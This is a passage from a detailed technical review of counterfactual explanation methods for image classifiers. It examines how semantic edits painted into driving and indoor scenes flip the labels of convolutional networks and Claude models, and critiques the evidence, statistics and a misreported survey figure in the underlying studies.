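They annotated the images with 324 concepts, one for each combination of shape, size, material and colour, where any of the four could be left out. "Grey cube", for example, is a subconcept of both "grey" and "cube". They then took test pictures that the network had put in the second class and counted the edits needed to reach the first. The main additions were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large", all of which include the planted colour. For the third class, which had no planted bias, the main additions were blue, yellow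 and sphere, as expected from its definition.

This is good evidence about the network only because the test pictures had random colours. A network that ignored colour would have put large cubes of every colour in the first class, so grey wouldn't have stood out. In the training pictures, every large cube in that class is grey, so the same count would have singled out grey for any accurate classifier. The method compares pictures that got different labels, so it can separate two features only if some pictures in the collection have one without the other.

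The second experiment, in which nobody had separated anything, used COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs with labelled objects, and an existing network for recognising places. To change "bedroom" to "kitchen", the edits mostly removed beds, other furniture and dogs and added refrigerators. To change "bedroom" to "veterinary office", they added cats and dogs and removed televisions and kitchen items, but not beds. Photographs labelled "veterinary office" tended to include beds, and some of the bedrooms were studio flats with part of a kitchen in view.

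For the label "computer room", the edits kept adding people and never computers, which looked like a bug at first. Filandrianos and colleagues checked the photographs with that label and found that most showed no computers, only people working in rooms that resembled laboratories. They concluded that people mattered more than laptops for this label.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. COCO has labels for people and laptops but none for "looks like a laboratory", so if the network responded to the room itself, the method could not have listed it. The choice of photographs also matters, because three of the five main searches used to build the collection required a person in the picture. The experiment did establish that the network gives the label "computer room" to many rooms without computers. This is useful to know, and no one had planted that behavior in the network.

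The explanations for single photographs have the same weakness. One gets from a bedroom to a photograph labelled "playhouse" by adding a child, and another gets from a bedroom to one labelled "veterinary office" by adding a cat. Both target photographs show bedrooms, so the network had mislabelled them. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that adding a child to a bedroom might make the network label it "playhouse". But they found a photograph of a different bedroom with a child in it, rather than adding a child to the original. The second photograph could also have had toys, bright walls or an odd camera angle that affected the label.

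### From sets to graphs

Dimitriou and colleagues use graphs because plain sets lose the number of objects and the relations between them. *Choose your Data Wisely* had partly fixed this by describing each image as a set of objects and each object as a set of concepts, so that a man's description can include "rides a bicycle". But two cyclists with the same description still merge into one, because a set cannot contain the same member twice.

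Finding the smallest set of edits is much harder with graphs than with sets. With sets, the weight given to turning a car into a bicycle doesn't depend on what happens to the person. In a graph it might. If both photographs show a man on a surfboard, matching man with man and board with board preserves the "on" link, while any other matching breaks it and requires more edits. The Hungarian algorithm needs a fixed weight for each pairing, so it no longer guarantees the smallest set of edits. Finding that set for two graphs is NP-hard, and an exact search can take exponential time.

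Dimitriou and colleagues avoid most of these searches with a graph neural network, a network that turns a graph into a list of numbers. Each node starts with numbers that represent its word, chosen so that related words get similar numbers. After several layers, the network combines the nodes into one list for the whole graph:

h = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ),

where uᵢ is the list for node i, the inner sum runs over the nodes linked to it, and n is the number of nodes. Training adjusts the network so that the squared distance between two graphs' lists approximates the cost of editing one graph into the other. To explain a photograph, the program finds the graph with the target label whose list is most similar, and works out the actual edits for that pair alone.

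They tested this on bird photographs and on two groups of 500 scenes from Visual Genome, whose images people have annotated with objects and relations. Training used the edit costs for about 70,000 of the roughly 125,000 pairs in each group of scenes. The time saved was modest at this size. For the birds, computing every edit cost took almost 13 hours and training took about 9, although each search afterwards took a fraction of a second.

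The program usually missed the nearest graph. Dimitriou and colleagues report that its first choice was the nearest one in 19% of cases for birds, and in 25% and 21% for the two groups of scenes. The nearest graph was among its first four choices a little under half the time. The reference costs used to judge these choices also came from an approximate algorithm. We should therefore read the paper's conclusion that its explanations "correspond to minimal edits" as meaning that they need fewer edits than those of some other methods. For birds, the program needed 10.5 edits on average, compared with 11.7 for *Choose your Data Wisely* and 13.1 for the region swaps of Vandenhende and colleagues. On one of the two groups of scenes, it needed very slightly more edits than *Choose your Data Wisely*.

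When student volunteers chose between two bird photographs as explanations for a third, they preferred the graph method's choice in 49% of cases and *Choose your Data Wisely*'s in 19%, and were undecided in the rest. Volunteers who learned from both the graphs and the pictures predicted the classifier's labels for new birds with 94% accuracy, compared with 89% for those who saw only the graphs.

*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) combines the three representations in one program. A user can choose plain sets for broad explanations, sets of sets for simple relations, or full graphs. Graphs can be handled in two modes. The more precise one trains on known edit costs, as before. The other, for larger collections, learns to compress graphs without being given any costs. In surveys, people judged the graphs it retrieved to be equivalent in meaning to the ones with the lowest exact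 edit cost, and often preferred them. This supports using the approximation, but it also suggests that the number of links in a hierarchy is at best a rough measure of what people mean by a small change.

One of the graph experiments used no neural classifier. Dimitriou and colleagues collected photographs from the web, sorted them by hand into "driver" and "pedestrian", and generated the graphs automatically. To get from pedestrian to driver, the edits added "helmet on head" and "man on bike" and removed "seat on bike". The removal makes sense because a rider's body hides the seat, but the researchers probably didn't sort the photographs by whether the seat was visible. So even when the labels come from people, who do use concepts, the list of edits mixes the reasons for a label with things that accompany it.

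### Cheapest in what sense?

Spanos and colleagues call the edit set "provably minimal" and write that applying all of it is guaranteed to change the label. But the matching algorithm guarantees only that, given the hierarchy and the annotations, no list of edits with a lower total weight turns the concepts of one photograph into those of the other.

A different hierarchy can give a different answer, even with the same photographs and classifier. Suppose we move Bicycle from Vehicle to a new category, Sports equipment. Turning the car into a bicycle then adds 4 to the total and deleting the person adds 1, which makes 5. Turning the person into a bicycle and deleting the car now also totals 5, as does deleting both and inserting a bicycle, so three explanations tie.

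The edit set also depends on which photographs are in the collection. If the collection had included a "Move" photograph with the person still on the pavement and no car or bicycle, the edit set would have been "delete the car", at a cost of 2, which is the explanation a driver would give. Without that photograph, the explanation includes a pedestrian who had nothing to do with stopping.

Dimitriou and colleagues insist on real target photographs to avoid creating impossible birds. They found that the region swaps of Vandenhende and colleagues turned a grey catbird into a "mockingbird" by adding only a striped pattern to its wing. The result had both a grey breast and a ring around the eye, which no mockingbird in the collection has. Listing every difference from a real mockingbird avoids this problem, but the list can include differences that weren't needed to change the classifier's prediction.

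The surplus can be large. For one convolutional network on Visual Genome, the two earlier methods list about 12 edits per photograph. When Spanos and colleagues painted edits into the photographs one at a time, the label changed after about 2.5 on average. Some of those early changes may come from flaws in the painting, but the gap is wide. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that part of the edit set may be enough. In that case, since every edit adds to the total being minimized, the full set gives the minimum only for matching that particular target, not for changing the label.

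The guarantee that the label changes also depends on the semantic-level assumption, which can fail even for people. In the driving scene, the edit set replaces the car with a bicycle and deletes the person. The edited photograph then contains a road, a building and a bicycle, just like the target. But the bicycle leans against the building in the target, whereas in the edited photograph it stands in the middle of the lane, where the car was, so a person would still say "Stop". A graph that recorded the bicycle's position would have shown this difference, but Spanos and colleagues leave relations between objects out of their calculation.

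With DenseNet-121 and the real driving photographs, the edits ran out before the label changed in 11% to 15% of cases, depending on the order of the edits. Each of these cases contradicts the guarantee as stated, although the cause could be the classifier, the painting or a misplaced bicycle.

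## What happened when semantic edits were painted into images and classifiers were asked again?

An edit set is only a list of words, such as "delete the car". Spanos and colleagues built a program to test whether classifiers respond to such edits. It paints the edits into the photograph one at a time and runs the classifier again after each one, stopping when the label changes or the list runs out. The researchers then showed people the resulting series of pictures and asked at which picture the label should change.

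### Painting one edit

If the next edit is "delete the car", GroundingDINO, a network that finds objects named in text, draws a box around the car. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) then traces the car's outline to make a mask. The program expands the mask by 35 pixels and softens its edge so that the new paint blends with its surroundings. Finally, an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints everything under the mask from scratch.

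The inpainting model needs a text prompt that describes what to paint. After a deletion, the prompt should name whatever the object was hiding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also one of the classifiers under test, looks at the picture and names this in a word or two. Its instructions include examples, such as a wall behind a painting and a bed behind a pillow. For an insertion, Claude names the thing that the new object should appear in front of, and the program looks for a suitable area there.

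Spanos and colleagues deliberately didn't train Stable Diffusion on the driving pictures. A model trained on them could learn what "Move" scenes usually look like and add some of that look to every edit, which might flip the label for reasons unrelated to the car. A model without this training has biases too, but they are the same for every classifier.

### Choosing the order of the edits

The order matters because the program stops at the first flip. If the car that blocks the lane comes last on the list, even a classifier that follows the human rule exactly will flip late. Spanos and colleagues tried three orders.

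In the local order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the next edit, given the current picture, a list of its objects, and the remaining additions and removals. The instructions give the example of a room with a couch, a lamp and a window, where the program has to add a bed, a curtain and a blanket and remove the lamp and the couch. Replacing the couch with the bed makes sense, as does hanging the curtain in front of the window. Putting the blanket on the couch doesn't, because removing the couch later would also remove the blanket. The instructions don't mention driving or the two labels, so Claude chooses edits that make sense in the picture, not those likely to flip a label.

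For the global order, the program works out the edit sets for all "Stop" photographs and ranks the edits by importance, the score that counts how often a concept is added or removed to reach the other label. It then goes down the ranking. If "delete bed" is at the top, the program removes the bed and runs the classifier, or goes on to the next edit if the picture has no bed.

The local-global order uses only the edits proposed for the picture at hand, but sorts them by their global importance.

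Each classifier has its own ranking of concepts, because the ranking depends on which photographs it labelled "Stop" and which "Move". The order of edits can therefore provide some test of whether the top-ranked concepts drive a classifier's labels. If they do, editing those concepts first should flip the label sooner than starting with the ones Claude finds sensible.

### Results on the driving scenes

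The driving photographs come from BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard-camera pictures. Spanos and colleagues tested four conventional networks on them: DenseNet-121, the Swin transformer, ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and EfficientNet (a convolutional network designed to need little computation). They also tested the three Claude models, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "thinking", a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering.

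In each cell below, the first number is the success rate in percent and the second is the average number of edits.

| Classifier | Local | Global | Local-global |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 88.9 / 4.77 | 85.8 / 5.37 | 84.8 / 5.23 |
| ConvNeXt | 95.36 / 4.91 | 81.4 / 5.86 | 82.09 / 5.81 |
| EfficientNet | 98.07 / 3.76 | 87.82 / 4.1 | 93.03 / 4.01 |
| Swin | 94.06 / 4.71 | 83.76 / 5.3 | 82.58 / 5.35 |
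| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.14 / 3.19 | 95.64 / 3.13 | 95.17 / 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.60 / 3.10 | 97.80 / 2.65 | 98.10 / 2.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 / 3.03 | 98.51 / 3.47 | 99.76 / 3.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 98.2 / 3.78 | 96.41 / 4.37 | 97.73 / 4.07 |

The Claude models changed their classification in at least 95% of cases regardless of the order of the edits, usually after three or four edits. DenseNet, ConvNeXt and Swin usually needed about five, and in the two orders that use importance, their classification didn't change in 14% to 19% of cases.

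For all four conventional networks, the local order gave the highest success rate and the fewest edits. DenseNet's label flipped after 4.77 edits when Claude chose the order, but after 5.37 when the program began with the concepts that best separated DenseNet's own "Stop" and "Move" photographs. Those concepts therefore don't seem to drive its labels, which supports the view that DenseNet doesn't use the listed concepts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the same pattern, with 3.03 edits in the local order and 3.47 in the global one. The rankings clearly helped only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

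The success rates also test the semantic-level assumption. If it holds and the editor makes no mistakes, applying the full edit set always flips the label, whatever the order. ConvNeXt's success rate was 95% in the local order and 82% in the local-global order, although both orders draw on the same edit set. So either ConvNeXt responded to something other than the concepts, or the order affected how accurately the editor made the edits.

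On DenseNet, painted concepts flipped labels slightly more often than TIME and much less often than ACE, two methods that ignore concepts. ACE, which searches with the classifier's gradient, flipped 99.9% of the labels on BDD100K, according to *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023). Jeanneret and colleagues report 81.8% for their black-box method TIME.

Spanos and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks don't reason like humans, partly because the success rate falls to between 84.8% and 88.9%. They name both DenseNet and ConvNeXt, but the range comes only from DenseNet. The rate is weak evidence, because a low rate may only mean that the editor can't paint the changes that would flip the label. A high rate wouldn't show that a classifier uses human concepts either, since ACE flips nearly every label without using any.

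FID measures how realistic the edited pictures remained by comparing the statistics of two collections of images. A lower value means that the collections are more alike. DenseNet's edited pictures scored between 82 and 99, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 43 and 63. ACE scored between 1 and 2, but *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* warns that FID favours methods that leave most pixels untouched, because the untouched pixels dominate the score. The same bias affects the comparison between DenseNet and Claude. More of the original photograph remains when a classifier flips after two edits than after five, so the FID scores partly reflect the number of edits.

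Jeanneret and colleagues add that FID depends on the number of images used, and that comparing it between methods with very different success rates is uninformative. Spanos and colleagues nevertheless write that their method makes better images than TIME when the classifier is a vision-language model. By FID, this is true only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in two of the three orders. TIME scored 51.5, and every other Claude result in the table is worse.

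Thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slower to flip. Averaged over the three orders, it needed 4.1 edits with thinking and 3.3 without. Spanos and colleagues connect this with reports that writing out reasoning can make a model worse at visual recognition, since words are a poor way to capture visual cues. (They also write that thinking lowers FID. Their figures show that it raises it, from about 69 to about 75, so they probably meant that the pictures got worse.)

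### Where people placed the flip

Edit counts alone can't show whether a classifier changes its label too late, because some scenes need several edits before the road is clear. Spanos and colleagues therefore asked 31 people to look at sequences from the driving experiment. Each person saw the original photograph, was told its label was "Stop", and then saw the numbered edited versions. They marked the step at which the label should change, or answered that it never should. They also judged whether the picture had severe visual flaws. Each sequence ended where the program had stopped, so nobody could mark a step later than the one where the classifier's label changed.

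The table gives the average number of edits before the classifier changed its answer and before people changed theirs, the difference between the two averages, and the share of pictures that people judged visually correct.

| Classifier | Classifier's flip | People's flip | Difference | Visually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 5.22 | 2.21 | 3.01 | 59.71% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 5.08 | 34.24% |
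| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 3.30 | 30.17% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 4.06 | 56.66% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 1.03 | 69.58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 81.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 1.13 | 79.98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 1.64 | 70.01% |

The conventional networks changed their classification three to five edits after people did, and the Claude models changed theirs one or two edits after. This is the paper's best evidence that the two kinds of model differ.

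The average number of edits before people flipped ranges from 1.33 to 2.69, because each classifier produced its own sequences. It is highest for the sequences from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Thinking raised this model's own average from 2.50 edits to 4.33, but people also flipped later on the sequences it produced with thinking, so part of the delay may be due to the pictures or the order of the edits rather than the model.

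The survey used only some of the sequences, and the models differed more on these than they did overall. ConvNeXt needed 7.35 edits in the survey and between 4.91 and 5.86 in the full experiment, while EfficientNet needed 5.96 and about 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, needed fewer edits in the survey than in the full experiment. Swin needed 3.8 more edits than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without thinking) in the survey, but only 1.8 more across all the scenes.

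The paper's appendix describes the distribution of step counts. For DenseNet's sequences, one step was the most common count overall, and in two of the orders no sequence took more than five. Spanos and colleagues discuss these as DenseNet's steps, but they are probably the people's answers. DenseNet's average of 5.22 is impossible if one step is the most common count and hardly any sequence takes more than five, while the people's average of 2.21 fits much better. On the sequences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced in the global order, one step was the only answer.

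Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that a late flip doesn't by itself prove that DenseNet works at a different semantic level, but their further support relies on a misreported figure. They write that 59.7% of DenseNet's pictures are visually incorrect by the time it flips, which would suggest that it responds to damage instead of meaning. In fact, 59.71% is the share that people judged correct, so only about 40% were visibly flawed. The appendix gives separate figures for the three orders, 64.58%, 57.89% and 56.67%, which confirm this because they average 59.71%.

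The corrected number weakens the argument in DenseNet's case, since its prediction usually flipped on pictures that people found acceptable. The argument fits ConvNeXt and EfficientNet better, because people rejected about two thirds of their pictures. FID and human judgments also differ on EfficientNet. Its pictures had an FID of 67 to 69, almost the same as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, but people accepted only 30% of EfficientNet's pictures, compared with 80% of Claude's.

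### Some scenes step by step

Spanos and colleagues show the scene with the removed car step by step, in local-global order. When the car disappears in step 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switches to "Move", as people do, so the program stops there for Claude.

DenseNet still returns "Stop", so the program continues down the list. By step 6, when DenseNet returns "Move", the pavement on the left and the building on the right have disappeared, and there is a halo in the picture, none of which matters to a driver. Spanos and colleagues conclude that DenseNet's flip relies on these unrelated features, which raises "significant doubts" about its semantic understanding.

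Removing the car wasn't enough to flip DenseNet from "Stop" to "Move" in this scene, but the car may still have mattered, because it was also missing from all the later pictures. Its removal at step 1 could have raised DenseNet's score for "Move" a long way, with the other edits then pushing the score over the threshold. Painting the car back into the final picture would help to test this. If DenseNet then returned to "Stop", removing the car had contributed to the flip.

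In another scene, from the appendix, the program removes a black car from the lane in step 1, and people say "Move". The classifier changes its answer only at step 3, after the program has removed the buildings ahead and left a black object in the upper right. In a second appendix scene, the program removes a white car in step 1, but the classifier changes its answer at step 2, when the program replaces a tree with a street light. Spanos and colleagues suspect that the classifier is biased towards certain concepts or even certain distributions of pixels.

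DenseNet and people changed their answers at the same point in two other scenes, after two edits in one and three in the other. In another scene, a classifier and people both switched when the editor removed a large car, although it left an obvious flaw in the car's place. Large cars are common in these photographs because the camera sits behind the windscreen, and they are among the hardest things to remove cleanly.

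On their project page, Spanos and colleagues give colour and texture as examples of unrelated factors that mislead conventional networks. They may well be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because no edit changed a scene's colour or texture without also changing its objects.

### The conclusion, and how well the numbers support it

Spanos and colleagues write that they "prove" that vision-language models have a "compatible semantic comprehension with humans" and that convolutional networks and vision transformers don't. In their conference slides, they say that conventional networks appear to classify images by statistical dependencies, without using semantic information.

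Versions of the paper differ on what the results mean for explanations. One calls it "pointless" to explain DenseNet in human-level semantics. The version in the conference proceedings uses milder wording, which fits the evidence much better. It says only that DenseNet's explanations are partially aligned with the human-level annotations, and that its features may be difficult to translate into concepts. It also describes the survey results as early insights, given the small number of participants.

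EfficientNet is the clearest exception to a division by type of model. In the local order it flipped in 98.07% of cases, more often than Claude 3 Haiku did in any order and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the same order. It also needed slightly fewer edits than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking in all three orders. Spanos and colleagues note that EfficientNet is quick and suggest that its lean design keeps it focused on the relevant parts of the picture. They didn't test this, and the survey results count against it. People accepted fewer of EfficientNet's pictures than of any other classifier's, and it flipped more than three edits later than they did.

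A classifier can have a high success rate and a low edit count and still disagree with people about when the label should change. From the figures for the full set of driving scenes alone, we would put EfficientNet close to the Claude models, so the evidence for the division comes mainly from the survey.

Spanos and colleagues also measured how confident the classifiers were after each edit. They used the probability that the last layer gives to the label for the conventional networks, and each model's seven answers per picture for the Claude models. Confidence tended to fall as the edits accumulated, but less so for the Claude models, and the researchers take this as a sign that those models are robust to flaws in the pictures. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because a model that only slightly favours "Move" might still answer "Move" all seven times and look completely confident.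 Among the conventional networks, EfficientNet had the highest probabilities, even though people thought its pictures were the worst.

### Which concepts mattered

The program can also count its edits across many photographs to find patterns in a classifier's decisions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common edits for changing the answer from "Stop" to "Move" were removing a car, a pole, a streetlight or a person. The list was similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking. For Claude 3 Haiku, the list was car, vegetation, pole and person.

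Spanos and colleagues conclude that Haiku wrongly links roadside vegetation with "Stop", and that it therefore needs about one more edit than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the full set of scenes, the average difference is closer to half an edit. The link is plausible, and looking at the success rate would not uncover this kind of bias.

But poles and streetlights don't block the road either, so if removing vegetation counts as a sign of bias in Haiku, removing them should count as one in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Spanos and colleagues present as the model that grasps the semantics of each class. They took it as a sign of the classifier's limited understanding when the white-car scene's label flipped after a street light replaced a tree. There may be reasons other than bias for removing the poles. Some carry traffic lights, and some may have come earlier in the list of edits than the one that flipped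 the label. The same reasons could apply to Haiku's vegetation.

They found no such pattern for the convolutional networks. They call the edits "sporadic" and infer that there is randomness in how these networks decide. But a trained convolutional network normally gives the same scores for the same picture, so the result must mean only that no concept on the list predicts the flips well. Something that isn't on the list may predict them perfectly.

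The evidence for this claim is each classifier's highest importance score and the number of concepts with nonzero scores. A classifier that depends on a few concepts should have a high top score and few nonzero scores.

| Classifier | Concepts with a score other than zero | Top importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 0.37 ± 0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 27 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
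| DenseNet-121 | 35 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |
| EfficientNet | 49 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |
| Swin | 55 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| ConvNeXt | 40 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |

By this measure, the Sonnet models stand out from all the other classifiers, but vision-language models as a group don't stand out from conventional networks. Haiku's top score is the same as DenseNet's, and its list is slightly longer. If these numbers mean that DenseNet's decisions are random, then Haiku's are random too.

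Two older results suggest what DenseNet may have been using. On the same "Stop" or "Move" task, Jeanneret and colleagues found that removing red lights and adding motion blur changed the network's label from "Stop" to "Move". They also noticed that ACE mainly made small changes to these scenes, such as altering the red lights. A red light is a reason a person would stop, whereas motion blur is only a good clue, because a camera in a moving car takes blurrier pictures than one in a stationary car. The concepts in Spanos and colleagues' experiment came from lists of the objects in each photograph. Blur isn't an object, so if DenseNet depends on it, none of the program's edits could have revealed this.

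The task's labels may also matter. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), who introduced the task in *STEEX*, trained their classifier on whether annotators had marked "Move forward" as an option for the driver. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) lists the reasons annotators could give for moving forward: the light is green, the road is clear, or the driver is following traffic. A driver who is following traffic has a car in front, so a network trained on these labels would have seen "Move" photographs with a car in the lane ahead. The presence of a car would then have been a less reliable sign of "Stop" than the scene with the removed car suggests.

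### The same test on indoor scenes

Spanos and colleagues repeated the experiment on scenes from Visual Genome, with labels such as "Bedroom". They used the randomly chosen scenes from *Structure Your Data* but left out the group chosen for its many relations between objects, because their method ignores relations. The conventional classifier was ResNet18, a small convolutional network used in the earlier work on semantic edits. As before, each cell gives the success rate in percent and the average number of edits.

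| Classifier | Local | Global | Local-global |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 96.41 / 2.53 | 97.77 / 2.54 | 98.43 / 2.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.59 / 2.06 | 99.49 / 2.74 | 99.77 / 2.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.36 / 2.68 | 98.13 / 2.68 | 98.87 / 2.96 |

The difference between ResNet18 and the two Claude models is gone. ResNet18 needed about 2.5 edits, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every order and about the same as Haiku. Its success rates are within a few points of theirs. Spanos and colleagues don't discuss this. They use the table to show that their program needs far fewer edits than earlier methods for all three classifiers.

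They compare importance scores in a similar way. For scenes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled "Bedroom", *Choose your Data Wisely* gave 121 edits a nonzero score, and their own program did so for only 12. They describe the shorter list as much less noisy. Some of the improvement comes from how they count, since the earlier method counts every difference between two photographs, whereas the new one stops once the label flips. The shorter list is still more useful because, unlike the longer one, it contains edits that someone has tested on the classifier.

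They also give image-quality scores for these scenes, which are similar for all three classifiers but seem to contain a mistake. Three of ResNet18's scores, including FID values of 90.42 and 81.90, are identical to DenseNet's scores on the driving scenes, although the networks, photographs and labels were all different. Someone probably copied them from one table to the other, so we can't use them to judge ResNet18's pictures. The edit counts and success rates don't overlap in this way.

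The ResNet18 result makes it hard to attribute DenseNet's late flips to convolutional networks in general, but it doesn't show that ResNet18 uses human concepts. In a bedroom, the bed is large and visually distinctive. Deleting it also removes the texture of the bedding, so a network that responds only to textures could flip just as early as one that recognises beds. In a driving scene, the car blocking the lane matters because of its position. It is usually one of several vehicles, so much of the texture associated with cars remains after the program removes that car.

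The survey covered only the driving scenes, so we don't know how many edits it would have taken for people to change the label of a bedroom. If they would have changed it after one edit, ResNet18 and both Claude models changed it later than people would have, by about the same amount.

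## Does a late label change reveal the classifier or a flaw in the test?

In the survey, people changed "Stop" to "Move" about three edits before DenseNet did. Spanos and colleagues see this as a sign that DenseNet doesn't use the concepts people use. But DenseNet's label would also change late if the editor left traces that kept the label at "Stop", or if the scene contained another reason to stop that nobody had listed.

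### Three assumptions in one test

A full edit set is only certain to flip the label if three things are true:

- The classifier's label depends only on the concepts in the picture.
- The editor makes the intended changes and no others.
- The list of concepts includes everything that matters for the label.

If the label doesn't flip, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. Economists call this a joint-hypothesis problem.

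Small flaws in the test can therefore look like a flaw in the classifier. Suppose a classifier follows concepts perfectly, but the editor makes a mistake in 10% of the scenes and the list leaves out something important in 5%. If either error keeps the label from changing, the label flips in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the scenes, which is within the range of DenseNet's success rates (84.8% to 88.9%).

The best reply is that the Claude models changed their labels in at least 95% of cases, with the same editing program and photographs from the same collection. That could not have happened if the program edited 10% of the scenes badly for every classifier. The comparison between classifiers is therefore more informative than any single success rate.

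Still, the same editor can affect some classifiers more than others. A classifier whose label changes after two edits is never tested on an image damaged by a sixth. Classifiers may also differ in how strongly they respond to traces of editing that people can't see. In *SAGI*, Giakoumoglou (2025) trained forensic networks on a new collection of inpainted pictures, and they became much better at locating the repainted regions. So inpainting leaves patterns that a network can learn to detect. DenseNet was trained on ordinary dashboard photographs, which would not have taught it to ignore such patterns. If they affect its label, it does differ from people, but it might still use concepts to classify unedited photographs.

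The survey avoids some of these problems because people judged the edited picture, not the list. The object detector works from a word such as "car", so on a busy street it could select the wrong car. People would then keep saying "Stop" too, and the delay wouldn't count against the classifier. The same is true if the list omits a red light. The difference between people and classifiers is therefore better evidence than the success rate, although it can't rule out traces that only the classifier responds to.

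### Early flips don't show up

The survey has its own blind spot, which comes from the stopping rule. Since each sequence ended at the classifier's flip, people who would have changed the label later had to answer "None of the above". Suppose people would always change the label at step 3:

| Classifier flips at step | People's answer | Recorded difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
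| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | None of the above | – | −1 |
| 1 | None of the above | – | −2 |

A classifier that flipped equally often at each of these steps would flip an average of 0.2 edits later than people. If we leave out the sequences without a marked step, the recorded average is 1.33. Spanos and colleagues don't explain how they counted "None of the above", so we can't correct their averages.

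Early flips matter as much as late ones. A classifier that switches to "Move" when a tree disappears, while a car still blocks the lane, disagrees with people as clearly as one that switches too late, and switching early would do more harm in a real car. A classifier that responded to something unrelated to the road would probably flip too early in some scenes and too late in others. The survey would record only the late flips, so the classifier would look slow rather than erratic.

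The stopping rule can't create late flips, however. In many sequences the conventional networks really did keep "Stop" after people had switched.

Short edit sequences may have made the Claude models seem to change labels later, relative to people, than they did, because people had few steps to choose from. Among the four Claude versions, people's average rises with the length of the sequence, from 1.33 edits for the version that needed 2.19 edits to 2.69 for the version that needed 4.33. Among the conventional networks, whose sequences averaged between 5.22 and 7.35 edits, people's average stays between 2.21 and 2.66. We would expect this if people usually want two or three edits before changing the label and the shorter sequences cut some of them off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then flip at about the same point as people, sometimes earlier, and DenseNet would still flip about three edits later.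 This is only a guess, because each classifier had its own edits.

The survey presented every original photograph as "Stop", but that label came from the classifier and could have been wrong. The earliest step people could mark was the first edit, so if DenseNet mistakenly labelled an open road "Stop", people would probably mark step 1, and every later edit would add to the difference. The survey would then be measuring an ordinary misclassification. Spanos and colleagues don't report how accurately each classifier labels unedited photographs, so we don't know how often this happened.

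### Every edit can spoil the picture

Spanos and colleagues also use the damage in the pictures as evidence against DenseNet. But longer sequences of edits give the editor more chances to damage a picture. If each edit damages a picture with probability 0.1, the share still undamaged after n edits is 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this share with what people reported.

| Classifier | Average edits | Clean according to 0.9ⁿ | Clean according to people |
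|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 5.22 | 58% | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 46% | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 53% | 30% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 51% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 74% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 79% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.33 | 63% | 70% |

For six of the eight, the formula comes within seven percentage points. (It is a rough check. The value 0.1 comes from fitting these same numbers, and using the average number of edits slightly understates the clean share when sequences differ in length.)

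We can also infer the damage per edit from people's answers. It is 9.4% for DenseNet and 9.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is nearly the same. DenseNet's pictures were worse because they had more edits, so the damage adds little evidence against DenseNet beyond the fact that it needed more edits.

If visible damage flipped DenseNet's label, the program would have tended to stop just after a botched edit, and DenseNet's final pictures would be worse than the number of edits predicts. They aren't, so visible damage probably isn't the trigger, though traces that people can't see might be.

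The formula fails for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, whose pictures imply damage of about 14% and 18% per edit. The classifiers may have flipped in response to the damage, which would be evidence of a mismatch. Or their edits may have been harder to paint, since each classifier had its own edit sets and ranking of concepts. We could find out by also asking people about the picture just before the flip. If the damage usually appears in the same step as the flip, it may have caused the flip.

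A damaged picture can still be useful as an explanation. Bender and colleagues argue in their work on SCE that a low-quality picture that clearly and correctly shows which features a classifier uses is more valuable than a high-quality one that doesn't.

### Claude's part in making the pictures

Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified pictures that it had helped to make by guiding the editor, so the pictures may suit Claude better than they suit DenseNet. For example, if Claude names "road" as the thing behind the car, the editor paints something that Claude is likely to recognise as road.

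The results don't suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained a large advantage from picking the edits. Such an advantage should have made it change its label soonest in the local order, but it changed latest in that order, while all four conventional networks changed soonest. People also judged a smaller share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own pictures correct in the local order (74%) than in the global order (77%) or the local-global order (88%).

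But Claude named the backgrounds in all three orders, so comparing the orders can't show whether that helped. A model from another company could name them instead, or a person could do so for a sample of scenes.

### Instructions and training labels

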